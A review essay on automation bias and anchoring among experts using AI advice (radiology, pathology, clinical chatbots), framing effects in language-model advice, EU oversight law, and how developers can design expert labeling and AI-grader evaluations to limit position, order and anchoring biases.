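A more encouraging result has the same problem. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's own, and 0.30 when it was further away. Pathologists may have recognised bad advice and partly discounted it. But those whose first estimates were unusually poor would tend to do better on a second look even without the AI, which would raise the apparent weight of good advice.

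More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues grouped people by years in pathology (under 5, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15) and found that reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up. The difference between the least and most experienced groups was therefore about 0.18 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.27). Since average reliance was 0.51, this implies about 0.64 for the least experienced group and 0.46 for the most experienced, who would still move almost halfway to the AI's number.

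Even this modest difference is uncertain. Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience. The researchers recruited volunteers through a professional network, and pathologists who volunteer for a study of AI may trust it more, or less, than their colleagues do. Experienced pathologists may also give steadier estimates from one occasion to the next, which would look like lower reliance in this design. The analysis also does not show whether experienced pathologists resisted wrong advice in particular or moved less toward all advice.

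### Radiologists with different levels of experience

Earlier radiology studies seem to disagree about whether experience protects people from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The accuracy figures in the table come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

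| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Fall | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points | 16 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points | 13 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points | 5.6 |

The very experienced group was clearly less susceptible by either measure. But it still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, and moderate experience gave almost no protection.

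In a much larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found that years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI help. They analysed data from 140 radiologists who gave probabilities for 15 possible findings on chest X-rays, with and without a real AI system. The AI's help reduced some radiologists' average error by more than a point on a 100-point scale and increased others' by more than a point. But when Yu and colleagues used the three characteristics to divide the radiologists into those expected to gain more and those expected to gain less, both groups improved by less than 0.1 points. The AI's accuracy mattered more, since larger errors in its predictions made its help less useful or harmful.

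Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happened when the advice was wrong, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of all the advice, right and wrong. An experienced radiologist who gives every suggestion little weight could get the same net benefit as a beginner who follows them all, because the radiologist would lose less from the wrong suggestions but also gain less from the right ones. Yu and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with experience protecting people from wrong advice.

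Yu and colleagues had the same problem that I described for the pathologists' second look. When they used the same X-rays to measure radiologists' unaided skill and their benefit from AI, the weakest radiologists seemed to gain the most. This pattern almost disappeared when they measured skill on one set of X-rays and benefit on another. It had appeared mostly because radiologists who had been unlucky without AI were less unlucky the next time.

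*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which beginners both gained and lost from using AI. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall, in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI system and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Three were residents with a year or less in neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists.

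The AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm in ten of the scans. Without the AI, the residents rated those spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings, but with it they did so in only 7. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The middle group's "certainly normal" ratings fell from 18 to 14, while the neuroradiologists' stayed at 19. However, the residents found only 69% of the real aneurysms by themselves and all of them with the AI. The neuroradiologists found at least 94% either way, so they had little to gain from it.

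This is the clearest sign that specialist knowledge can protect people from wrong AI advice, but each group had only three members, so one stubborn or trusting person could change a group's result. The scans also came from the neuroradiologists' own speciality, where they could tell that a loop in a blood vessel was harmless. *Stuck on Suggestions* classified people by years in the field, which is a weaker guide to skill at the specific task. In studies of anchoring among valuers and lawyers, knowledge of the quantity in question also protected people more than a job title did.

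Specialists in such studies may sometimes follow AI advice they don't believe. Two of Kim and colleagues' radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. If a radiologist orders an unnecessary scan because she fears a lawsuit, not because she misjudged the image, learning more about aneurysms wouldn't change her decision.

A radiologist who knows exactly what a tumour looks like may also miss one because she barely inspects that part of the image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, describes a study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Overlooking what the system didn't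 flag is the second kind of automation bias, and experiments that only plant false findings can't detect it.

### When resistance is a mistake

Low reliance on AI makes experts look less susceptible, but it can make them less accurate. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews evidence that experts tend to discount even advice that is better than their own judgment, while novices tend to accept even poor advice. Professional forecasters used an algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy. Experienced radiologists are more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their initial diagnosis.

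To distinguish good judgment from stubbornness, a study needs to measure how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both among cadets at the United States Military Academy and a sample of the American public. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets' training might have helped them spot errors, or it might have made them more likely to trust themselves whatever the AI recommended. The cadets also differed from the public in age, and the academy had selected them, so we can't assume that military knowledge caused the difference.

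Resisting AI advice does more harm as AI improves. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, as described by the trade magazine Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms the two working together. If so, a specialist who gives her own view much weight in such a task will lower average accuracy. She could still be useful if she catches rare, catastrophic errors, but those are the cases in which automation bias does harm, by leading reviewers to accept the AI's mistakes.

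### Physicians and a chatbot's planted errors

Most of this evidence concerns images and numbers. A chatbot's advice comes as fluent prose, which could make its errors more convincing. Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of such errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate AI output critically.

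The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. One group of 22 received unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that roughly 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

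The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for its reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group (an adjusted difference of 14 points, 95% confidence interval 8 to 20). It chose the correct top diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the group with flawed advice got about 62% of the other three right, about 29 points below the other group.

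The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but the control group had good AI advice on all six cases, and no group worked without AI. The gap therefore combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 62% of the altered cases correctly, the errors caused no net loss of accuracy. I doubt that the loss of good advice explains the whole gap, but a third group without AI could have ruled this out. The trial also had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped. If the physicians were misled, it shows only that the training did not make them immune to flawed advice.

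In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection, that any wrong information would have had the same effect. A misleading note from a colleague or an error in a textbook might have lowered the scores just as much. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes, offers some support for this. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Accuracy was worse when the advice was wrong, whatever the label. Other research has given conflicting results on whether people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's.

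If the objection is right, the physicians were swayed mainly by a general tendency to accept plausible answers rather than by a special trust in AI. Emergency physicians similarly appeared to test less for blood clots because of what nurses had written in their notes. Teaching physicians to distrust AI would then do little, since they would respond the same way to a colleague. The errors would be no less dangerous, though, because a chatbot can offer advice on every case a doctor sees, which few colleagues have time to do.

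### Learning that the advice is wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians mostly did not learn to ignore an unreliable AI system, even though they saw its results. The physicians averaged 11 to 13 years of experience. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

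The patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

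| Experiment | Label | Patients given the drug | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First (105 physicians) | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second (118 physicians) | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The label changed the effectiveness ratings by about 20 points in both experiments (d = 0.70 and 0.69). In the first experiment, each physician withheld an effective drug from about ten more imaginary patients in the "low sensitivity" group than in the other group, which prevented about five more recoveries.

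The feedback was excellent by Kahneman and Klein's standards because it was immediate and clear. But the label influenced whom the physicians chose to treat, and therefore what evidence they saw. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered anyway. Their ratings for this group were close to 70 in both experiments, as if they had noticed that 70% of treated patients recovered but had not subtracted those who would have recovered without treatment.

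But a lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated. Treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate on average, yet physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 47. This illusion that the drug worked is separate from the effect of the AI's label, and physicians could have had it with no AI involved.

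The same researchers had found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, but this doesn't establish that physicians are equally susceptible, because the earlier experiments did not describe the classification as AI-based and no experiment compared the two groups directly. The researchers also invented the disease so that prior medical knowledge could not influence the results. A cardiologist would have far better grounds for doubting a label that contradicted what she knew about a real heart drug. The experiments therefore test whether physicians' general training makes them better at learning from outcomes, and they offer little sign that it does.

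The physicians were also not told whether the system had been validated, and many probably assumed it had. Vinas and colleagues think the physicians would have paid more attention to the recoveries if the instructions had described the system as experimental. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability made no detectable difference to how much the labels influenced whom they treated, so recruiting physicians who are sceptical of AI may not prevent that influence.

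### Framing in AI-written advice

AI advice can also vary with the wording of the question, so a specialist may receive a recommendation shaped by someone else's framing. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, using 240 realistic decisions in medicine, finance, careers and law. They presented each decision to seven language models at four levels of probability, in both gain and loss wordings, such as "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding". The models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

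The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Direct switches between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". Some of these changes could have occurred because a model can give different answers to the same question. But in a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed only 7% of the time when the identical question was repeated, compared with 34% when the wording changed.

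Rates ranged from 63% for GPT-4o-mini to 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B, with GPT-5 at 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23%. These models are all older than today's best, so current rates may differ.

The change in wording also affected how the advice read. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers on five-point scales, without knowing which wording had produced each answer. They found the answers to questions worded in terms of losses riskier in tone (3.5 against 3.2) and more directive (3.6 against 3.2).

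Suppose a colleague asks a chatbot about an operation with a "60% chance of not succeeding" and forwards its fairly firm "no" to a surgeon. If the colleague had written "40% chance of success", the chatbot might have answered "uncertain". Even a surgeon who is immune to framing would not be protected, because the wording would have changed the recommendation itself, and she sees only one version.

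The surgeon's knowledge would help if she went back to the original probability and reached her own view before reading the AI's advice. Otherwise, she may take the firm "no" as evidence about the operation when it partly reflects how her colleague phrased the question. Sher and McKenzie's argument implies that a colleague who words the question in terms of losses might be worried, perhaps for a good reason. But by the time the surgeon reads the answer, that hint looks like the AI's own assessment.

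Putting both probabilities in the question worked best in the study. It cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34% to 7%, about as low as the rate for repeated identical questions. An instruction to identify both probabilities and ignore the wording cut it only to 23%. The two remedies have had similar results in people. Stating both outcomes removed the framing effect in the disease problem, while telling philosophers to reflect did not detectably reduce it. Stating both probabilities makes the advice more consistent but not necessarily better, and most of the 240 decisions had no agreed right answer to check it against.

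### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch such failures in high-risk systems, which include many used in healthcare. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. The article emphasizes awareness of this bias for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

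Under the Act's original timetable, these requirements would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

On this evidence, awareness of a language model's limits is a weak safeguard. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had spent 20 hours learning about those limits, and those who received flawed advice still did much worse than those who didn't. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to resist a system's errors, but it does not require anyone to test this by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

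## Recruiting expert labelers and setting up their work

Developers who pay people to grade AI outputs can decide what the graders see and in what order, so they can prevent many framing, order and anchoring effects through task design. Many developers also pay extra for specialists. Specialists know more about the subject, but the experiments on physicians, judges and accountants give little reason to expect them to be less susceptible to these effects.

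### What developers hire specialists for

For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. They recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average), who had to pass a video interview, a background check, some training and a quiz. People from the relevant occupation then compared unlabelled work by humans and models. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

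Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected more than 40,000 comparisons of AI answers as training data for the chip company NVIDIA. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, programming questions to people who had worked as software engineers, and general questions to people who had met lower entry requirements.

Specialists also check criticism written by AI. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The work took 469 hours, or about seven minutes per judgment. Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms, and the table below shows how well they agreed. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The chance column is calculated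 from the other two.

| Judgment | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 80% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 42% | 0.31 |
| Is the evidence for it sufficient? | 88.0% | 86% | 0.12 |

How reliable the scientists look depends on how their agreement is measured. They seem to agree much more about correctness than about significance, but most of the criticisms were correct, so two people who ticked "correct" almost every time would also agree on most of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about equally modest for the two questions. Kim and colleagues prefer another correction, which works better when answers are lopsided and gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.

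Data cleaning can also raise the agreement that developers report. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure that penalises large disagreements more heavily. But they had collected three to five judgments of each pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart, so some of the agreement comes from the filtering. Agreement rates also don't measure susceptibility, since graders who share a bias will agree with each other.

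### What specialist knowledge adds

People without specialist knowledge catch some kinds of error far better than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 crowdworkers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typos and about 77% of those that came from the wrong table cell. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which figures count, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

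One of the AI's figures was correct, but recognising this required knowing the two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of the workers judged it correctly. All the workers saw the same ten tables, so each of these rates is based on very few examples. The study also had no group of experts to compare with the crowdworkers.

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study supplied another kind of knowledge, about the norms of their fields. An AI reviewer criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. That was true, but a physicist explained that collaborations at CERN normally keep this material internal. Missing a field's norms was the weakness the scientists noted most often in the AI reviews.

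Knowledge like this should also make judgments less sensitive to wording and order when it settles the answer. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites survey research in which wording and order affected answers about opinions more than answers about facts. Specialists should therefore be less affected when they check facts than when they judge tone or usefulness.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether expertise makes labelers less susceptible to framing, order and anchoring effects, by giving experts and novices the same AI outputs and varying the wording, the order or a pre-filled answer. The available comparisons mostly measure agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers repeated labeling tasks from published studies, and language models agreed with the other human annotators more than the crowdworkers did. That is a reason to doubt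 the crowdworkers' labels, but it doesn't show that presentation affects them more than it affects experts.

### Pre-filled answers

Many labeling systems fill in an answer for a person to check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how this changes the labels by asking 410 crowdworkers to tag quotations from community discussions with themes such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people tagged each quotation, either unaided or after seeing tags suggested by a language model. The table shows the share of GPT-4's tags that the workers also chose in the main experiment, which used discussions about COVID-19 in New York.

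| Workers who had to choose the tag | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions, and in one of them workers were told that the suggestions came from AI. The suggestions didn't save time, but workers who saw them felt more confident.

Workers moved toward the tags suggested by whichever model they saw, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Schroeder and colleagues compared sets of tags using F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well two sets match. Each model scored 0.79 against the workers who had seen its suggestions, but the two models scored only 0.62 against each other. The workers must therefore have been following, at least in part, the model they happened to see, though tagging is a matter of interpretation and GPT-4 might also have pointed out good tags that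 the unaided workers missed.

Pre-filled labels can mislead a developer about both the model and the labelers. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers' tags, but the same model would have scored 0.79 against the assisted tags. The labelers would also look more reliable, because people who see the same suggestion tend to agree. High agreement on pre-filled labels can therefore be a sign of anchoring.

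Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would anchor less. Experts are unlikely to be immune, since physicians did much worse with flawed chatbot advice than with good advice.

In *Bias in the Loop*, half of the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. The incentive was weak, though, since a worker with an average chance of winning could expect only about 7.5p on top of the £1.95 base pay.

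Having to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's figure took more effort and led workers to make fewer corrections. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct figures. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 68% for workers who had to type a value and 66% for those who didn't.

Workers who were sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Suspicion helped because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same attitude might do more harm than good.

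### Position and sequence

Evidence on whether people favour the first or second of two answers is mixed. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, raters favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), fluent speakers of seven languages compared AI answers and, excluding ties, preferred the first 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety. But stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and more of the first answers in *PRIMEAPE*, which could explain the difference.

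Placing the answers in random order removes that problem. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the order was random and people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, so the average person may have little or no position bias when comparing two answers.

Wang and colleagues' data come closest to a comparison of experts with other labelers. Raters used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), so an average far from zero could indicate a position bias. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

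| Pool | Entry requirement | Average preference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | No specialist requirement | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Science | Relevant degree | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| Programming | Work as a software engineer | −0.13 | −0.17 to −0.09 |

The science graduates did no better or worse than the general pool, while the engineers leaned slightly toward the first answer. All three averages are tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 2. The pools also judged different questions, and some models' answers may have appeared first more often than others', which could explain the engineers' result. The table shows no sign that specialists are less prone to position bias, but these problems make it a poor test.

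Position seems to matter more in longer lists. In August 2009, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange began shuffling tied answers instead of listing them from oldest to newest. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment. Users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random, and this advantage grew with the number of answers. An earlier analysis of the same change, which apparently pooled all the data, had found no significant effect.

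A grade can also depend on the items that came before. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), researchers gave 240 workers the same five items to score, using all 120 possible orders. Workers gave good and bad items more similar scores at the start of the sequence than at the end, perhaps because they were saving the extreme scores for later. A few practice items that cover the full range of quality might reduce this problem by showing labelers what to expect.

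An annotator who worked on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a contrast effect. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator tended to give the next text a lower subjectivity score. This is only one person's impression, but similar effects have appeared in ratings of emotional intensity and product reviews.

Workers' early experience with an AI does not always affect how they treat its later output. In *Bias in the Loop*, the AI's first three figures were all correct for some workers and all incorrect for others, but this made no detectable difference to how they treated the next seven.

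The layout of the questions also affects the labels. When annotators in *Annotation Sensitivity* judged tweets for hate speech and offensive language on a single screen, they labelled 41.3% as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. With another arrangement of the questions, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%.

### Why screening for resistance doesn't work

No test can currently identify applicants who reliably resist anchors, so developers cannot use one to choose whom to hire. A reliable test would rank people similarly whichever questions it used. Röseler and colleagues collected 41 studies in which a total of 9,825 people each answered several anchoring questions. The average correlation between people's scores on different questions was only about 0.13, so someone who resisted one anchor was barely more likely to resist another.

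A longer test can sometimes solve this problem, because chance variation averages out over many questions. The standard formula is:

*reliability* = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between them. If *r* is 0.13, a 17-question test should have a reliability of about 0.7, which would be high enough to be useful.

Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, found much lower reliability. They asked 78 people questions on varied subjects and scored the answers to the 17 usable questions in four ways. The best method had a reliability of 0.15 and the other three had none. Even with the best method, an applicant who scored one standard deviation above average would be expected to score only 0.15 standard deviations above average on a similar test.

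The anchors significantly affected answers to 14 of the 17 questions, even though the researchers had explained anchoring to the participants and asked them to resist it. A group can therefore be highly susceptible to anchoring without some members being consistently more susceptible than others. How far an anchor moves someone's answer may depend mostly on what they know about each question.

The few tests that seemed reliable were probably measuring something other than susceptibility to anchoring. For example, if a test uses only high anchors, people who tend to give big numbers will seem consistently susceptible. Röseler and colleagues had no data from experts, so a test might work better with them, but nobody has shown that it does.

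People differ reliably in how much weight they give to advice, but hiring labelers who give it little weight would bring in some who are merely stubborn.

Extreme position bias is easier to spot. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) reports that one annotator chose the left-hand image in all 96 comparisons. Among 346 people who compared the difficulty of texts, the analysis flagged six for favouring one side. Such people may be clicking without looking. A developer can find them in its own records if it varies and logs the side on which each answer appears.

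Applicants' knowledge is also easier to test than their resistance to anchors. A trial task with realistic errors shows whether applicants can catch the mistakes the job would require them to find.

### Setting up the work

Most of the useful precautions are cheap. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators took 12 minutes per comparison and earned an average of $25 an hour, so each comparison cost about $5. At that rate, one judgment on each of 1,000 pairs costs $5,000. The table shows what each precaution would add to that, assuming every extra judgment also costs $5.

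| Precaution | Extra judgments | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment before any AI answer, for a random tenth of the pairs | 100 | $500 |
| Counterbalanced order | 0 | Almost nothing |
| Neutral wording | 0 | A few hours of drafting |
| Three independent raters instead of one | 2,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 planted errors | 100 | $500, plus the cost of writing them |
| 100 hidden repeats | 100 | $500 |

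Those annotators were judging questions that require no specialist knowledge. Specialists cost more per hour and often need longer.

If labelers record a first judgment before they see an AI's answer or score, the developer gets a label that the AI can't have influenced. The labelers can then look at the AI's answer and revise, much as forensic examiners describe a crime-scene mark before they see the suspect's print. The final label may still be biased, because a person's own first estimate can act as a second anchor, as Röseler and colleagues point out. The developer should therefore keep both the first and final labels. Collecting both for a random tenth of the work is enough to estimate how much the AI's answers change people's judgments.

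Neutral wording means asking the question without suggesting an answer. The form in *Bias in the Loop* stated the AI's figure and asked whether it was correct, whereas a neutral form would just ask for the figure. If an AI answer describes a risk, the form can show both the survival rate and the death rate. Small changes in the question can also affect answers, as when surveys ask whether the government should "forbid" rather than "allow" cigarette advertising.

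Hiding where an answer came from can take more than removing the model's name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the text unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so some graders may have guessed which model they were judging.

Using several raters reduces random error. Suppose each expert picks the better of two answers 82% of the time, so that two experts would agree about as often as in *GDPval* (71%). If their errors are independent, a majority of three experts picks the better answer 91% of the time. But a majority vote helps much less if all three see the same misleading suggestion, because they will tend to make the same mistake. Raters should therefore work without seeing each other's judgments, and the order of the two answers should vary between raters.

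Grading by specialists can be expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three pieces of work from each model on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each piece. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours of specialist time.

Planted errors test whether reviewers are checking the work. About 100 are enough to estimate reviewers' catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. They should include mistakes of substance, since a reviewer who catches every misplaced digit may still miss a broken rule. Some should be omissions, because reviewers tend to overlook what an AI leaves out. The test also needs correct answers, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

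Repeating some items without telling labelers shows how often they change their answers when nothing else has changed. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labeled rhetorical contrasts in research papers, partly by whether they found them annoying. When 80 items came up again, one annotator changed 19 labels (24%) and the other changed 13 (16%). Without this baseline, a developer who reversed the order and saw 25% of answers change might attribute all the changes to the order.

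### Counterbalancing and the cost of an audit

Counterbalancing corrects an error that hiring more experts can't. Suppose people would prefer answer A to answer B 55% of the time if position had no influence, but A gains 8 percentage points when it comes first and loses 8 when it comes second. If A always comes first, it wins 63% of the time. If it always comes second, it wins 47% of the time and looks like the worse answer. Collecting more judgments doesn't fix this. When A always comes first, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 68% with 400 judgments and from 62% to 64% with 10,000, so the developer gets a more precise estimate that is still 8 points too high.

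If each answer comes first half the time, the 63% and 47% average to 55%, the right figure. This corrects the comparison between A and B, but at least 16 of every 100 individual judgments still depend on the order. That may not matter for ranking two models, but it adds noise if each label becomes training data. A developer can reduce the noise by having different people judge each pair in both orders and treating a split verdict as a tie, which doubles the cost.

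Most labelers may show a smaller effect than this, given the results with randomly placed answers. A developer can find out by auditing its own labelers.

The number of judgments it needs depends on what it wants to know. Suppose novices choose an answer 16 percentage points more often when it comes first than when it comes second, as in the example above, and experts only 8 points more often. Showing that the experts shift less requires four groups of judgments, one for each combination of expertise and order. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number in each group is:

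(1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 ÷ 0.08² = 1,225

The first bracket comes from the significance level and the chance of detection, 0.25 is the variance of a choice close to 50/50, and 0.08 is the difference between the two shifts. The 4 appears because the comparison involves four percentages, each with its own random error.

The audit therefore needs 4,900 judgments, or $24,500 at $5 each. If every comparison took an hour, as in *GDPval*, the experts' half alone would take 2,450 hours, so it makes sense to use short tasks. The calculation also assumes that the judgments are independent. If a few people supply most of them, and position affects some people more than others, the audit needs more judgments, preferably from more people.

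Most developers need to know whether their own labelers' judgments shift at all, not whether their experts are steadier than novices. Detecting an 8-point shift between the two orders takes only about 613 judgments in each order, or 1,225 in total. The same design works for anchoring if the developer randomly shows labelers a high or a low provisional score.

### AI graders

Replacing people with an AI grader doesn't remove these effects. The AI grader in *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement among the experts, but graders with similar agreement rates can have different biases. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, people showed no overall preference for the first or second answer, but all three AI judges favoured the second, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose more than 60% of the time.

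Language models can favour either the first or the second text they are shown. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts. In the median run, order alone decided 40% of the choices. One model picked the first text 11% of the time when judging film summaries, and another picked it 92% of the time when judging product descriptions. The models in these two runs, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, are far behind today's best, so current graders may do better.

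Kim and colleagues found signs of anchoring when they tested whether AI could judge criticisms in place of the scientists. The AI graders agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. But a grader judged all the criticisms of a paper in one conversation, and its early verdicts seemed to influence later ones. In one case, some of a human reviewer's comments were apparently about a different paper. Once the grader detected this, it began rejecting all of that reviewer's comments, including those that were about the right paper.

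In another case, several AI reviewers complained about a lack of replication in the same paper. The grader rated all three complaints significant, with nearly identical reasoning, while the experts consistently rated them only marginally significant. The grader might have anchored on its first rating, but it might also have overrated each complaint if it had seen them separately. Kim and colleagues suggest judging each criticism on its own but don't report a test of this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* gives some reason to think judging them separately would matter, since language models answered the same questions differently when they received them together rather than one at a time.

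The grader also seemed to accept criticisms too readily when they used technical language. AI reviewers wrote ten of the 13 criticisms that it accepted and both experts rejected, but only about a third of all the criticisms in the study.

Position bias is easier to correct in an AI grader than in a person. The developer can present each pair of answers in both orders, using separate conversations so that the grader doesn't see its first verdict when it gives the second. This doubles the number of model calls but usually costs far less than a second hour of a specialist's time. Swapping the order doesn't remove other biases. Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of twelve AI judges favoured longer answers more often than people did, and that many preferred answers from their own model family. The judges could also write explanations supporting verdicts that people disagreed with, so a persuasive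 explanation is not evidence that a grade is right.
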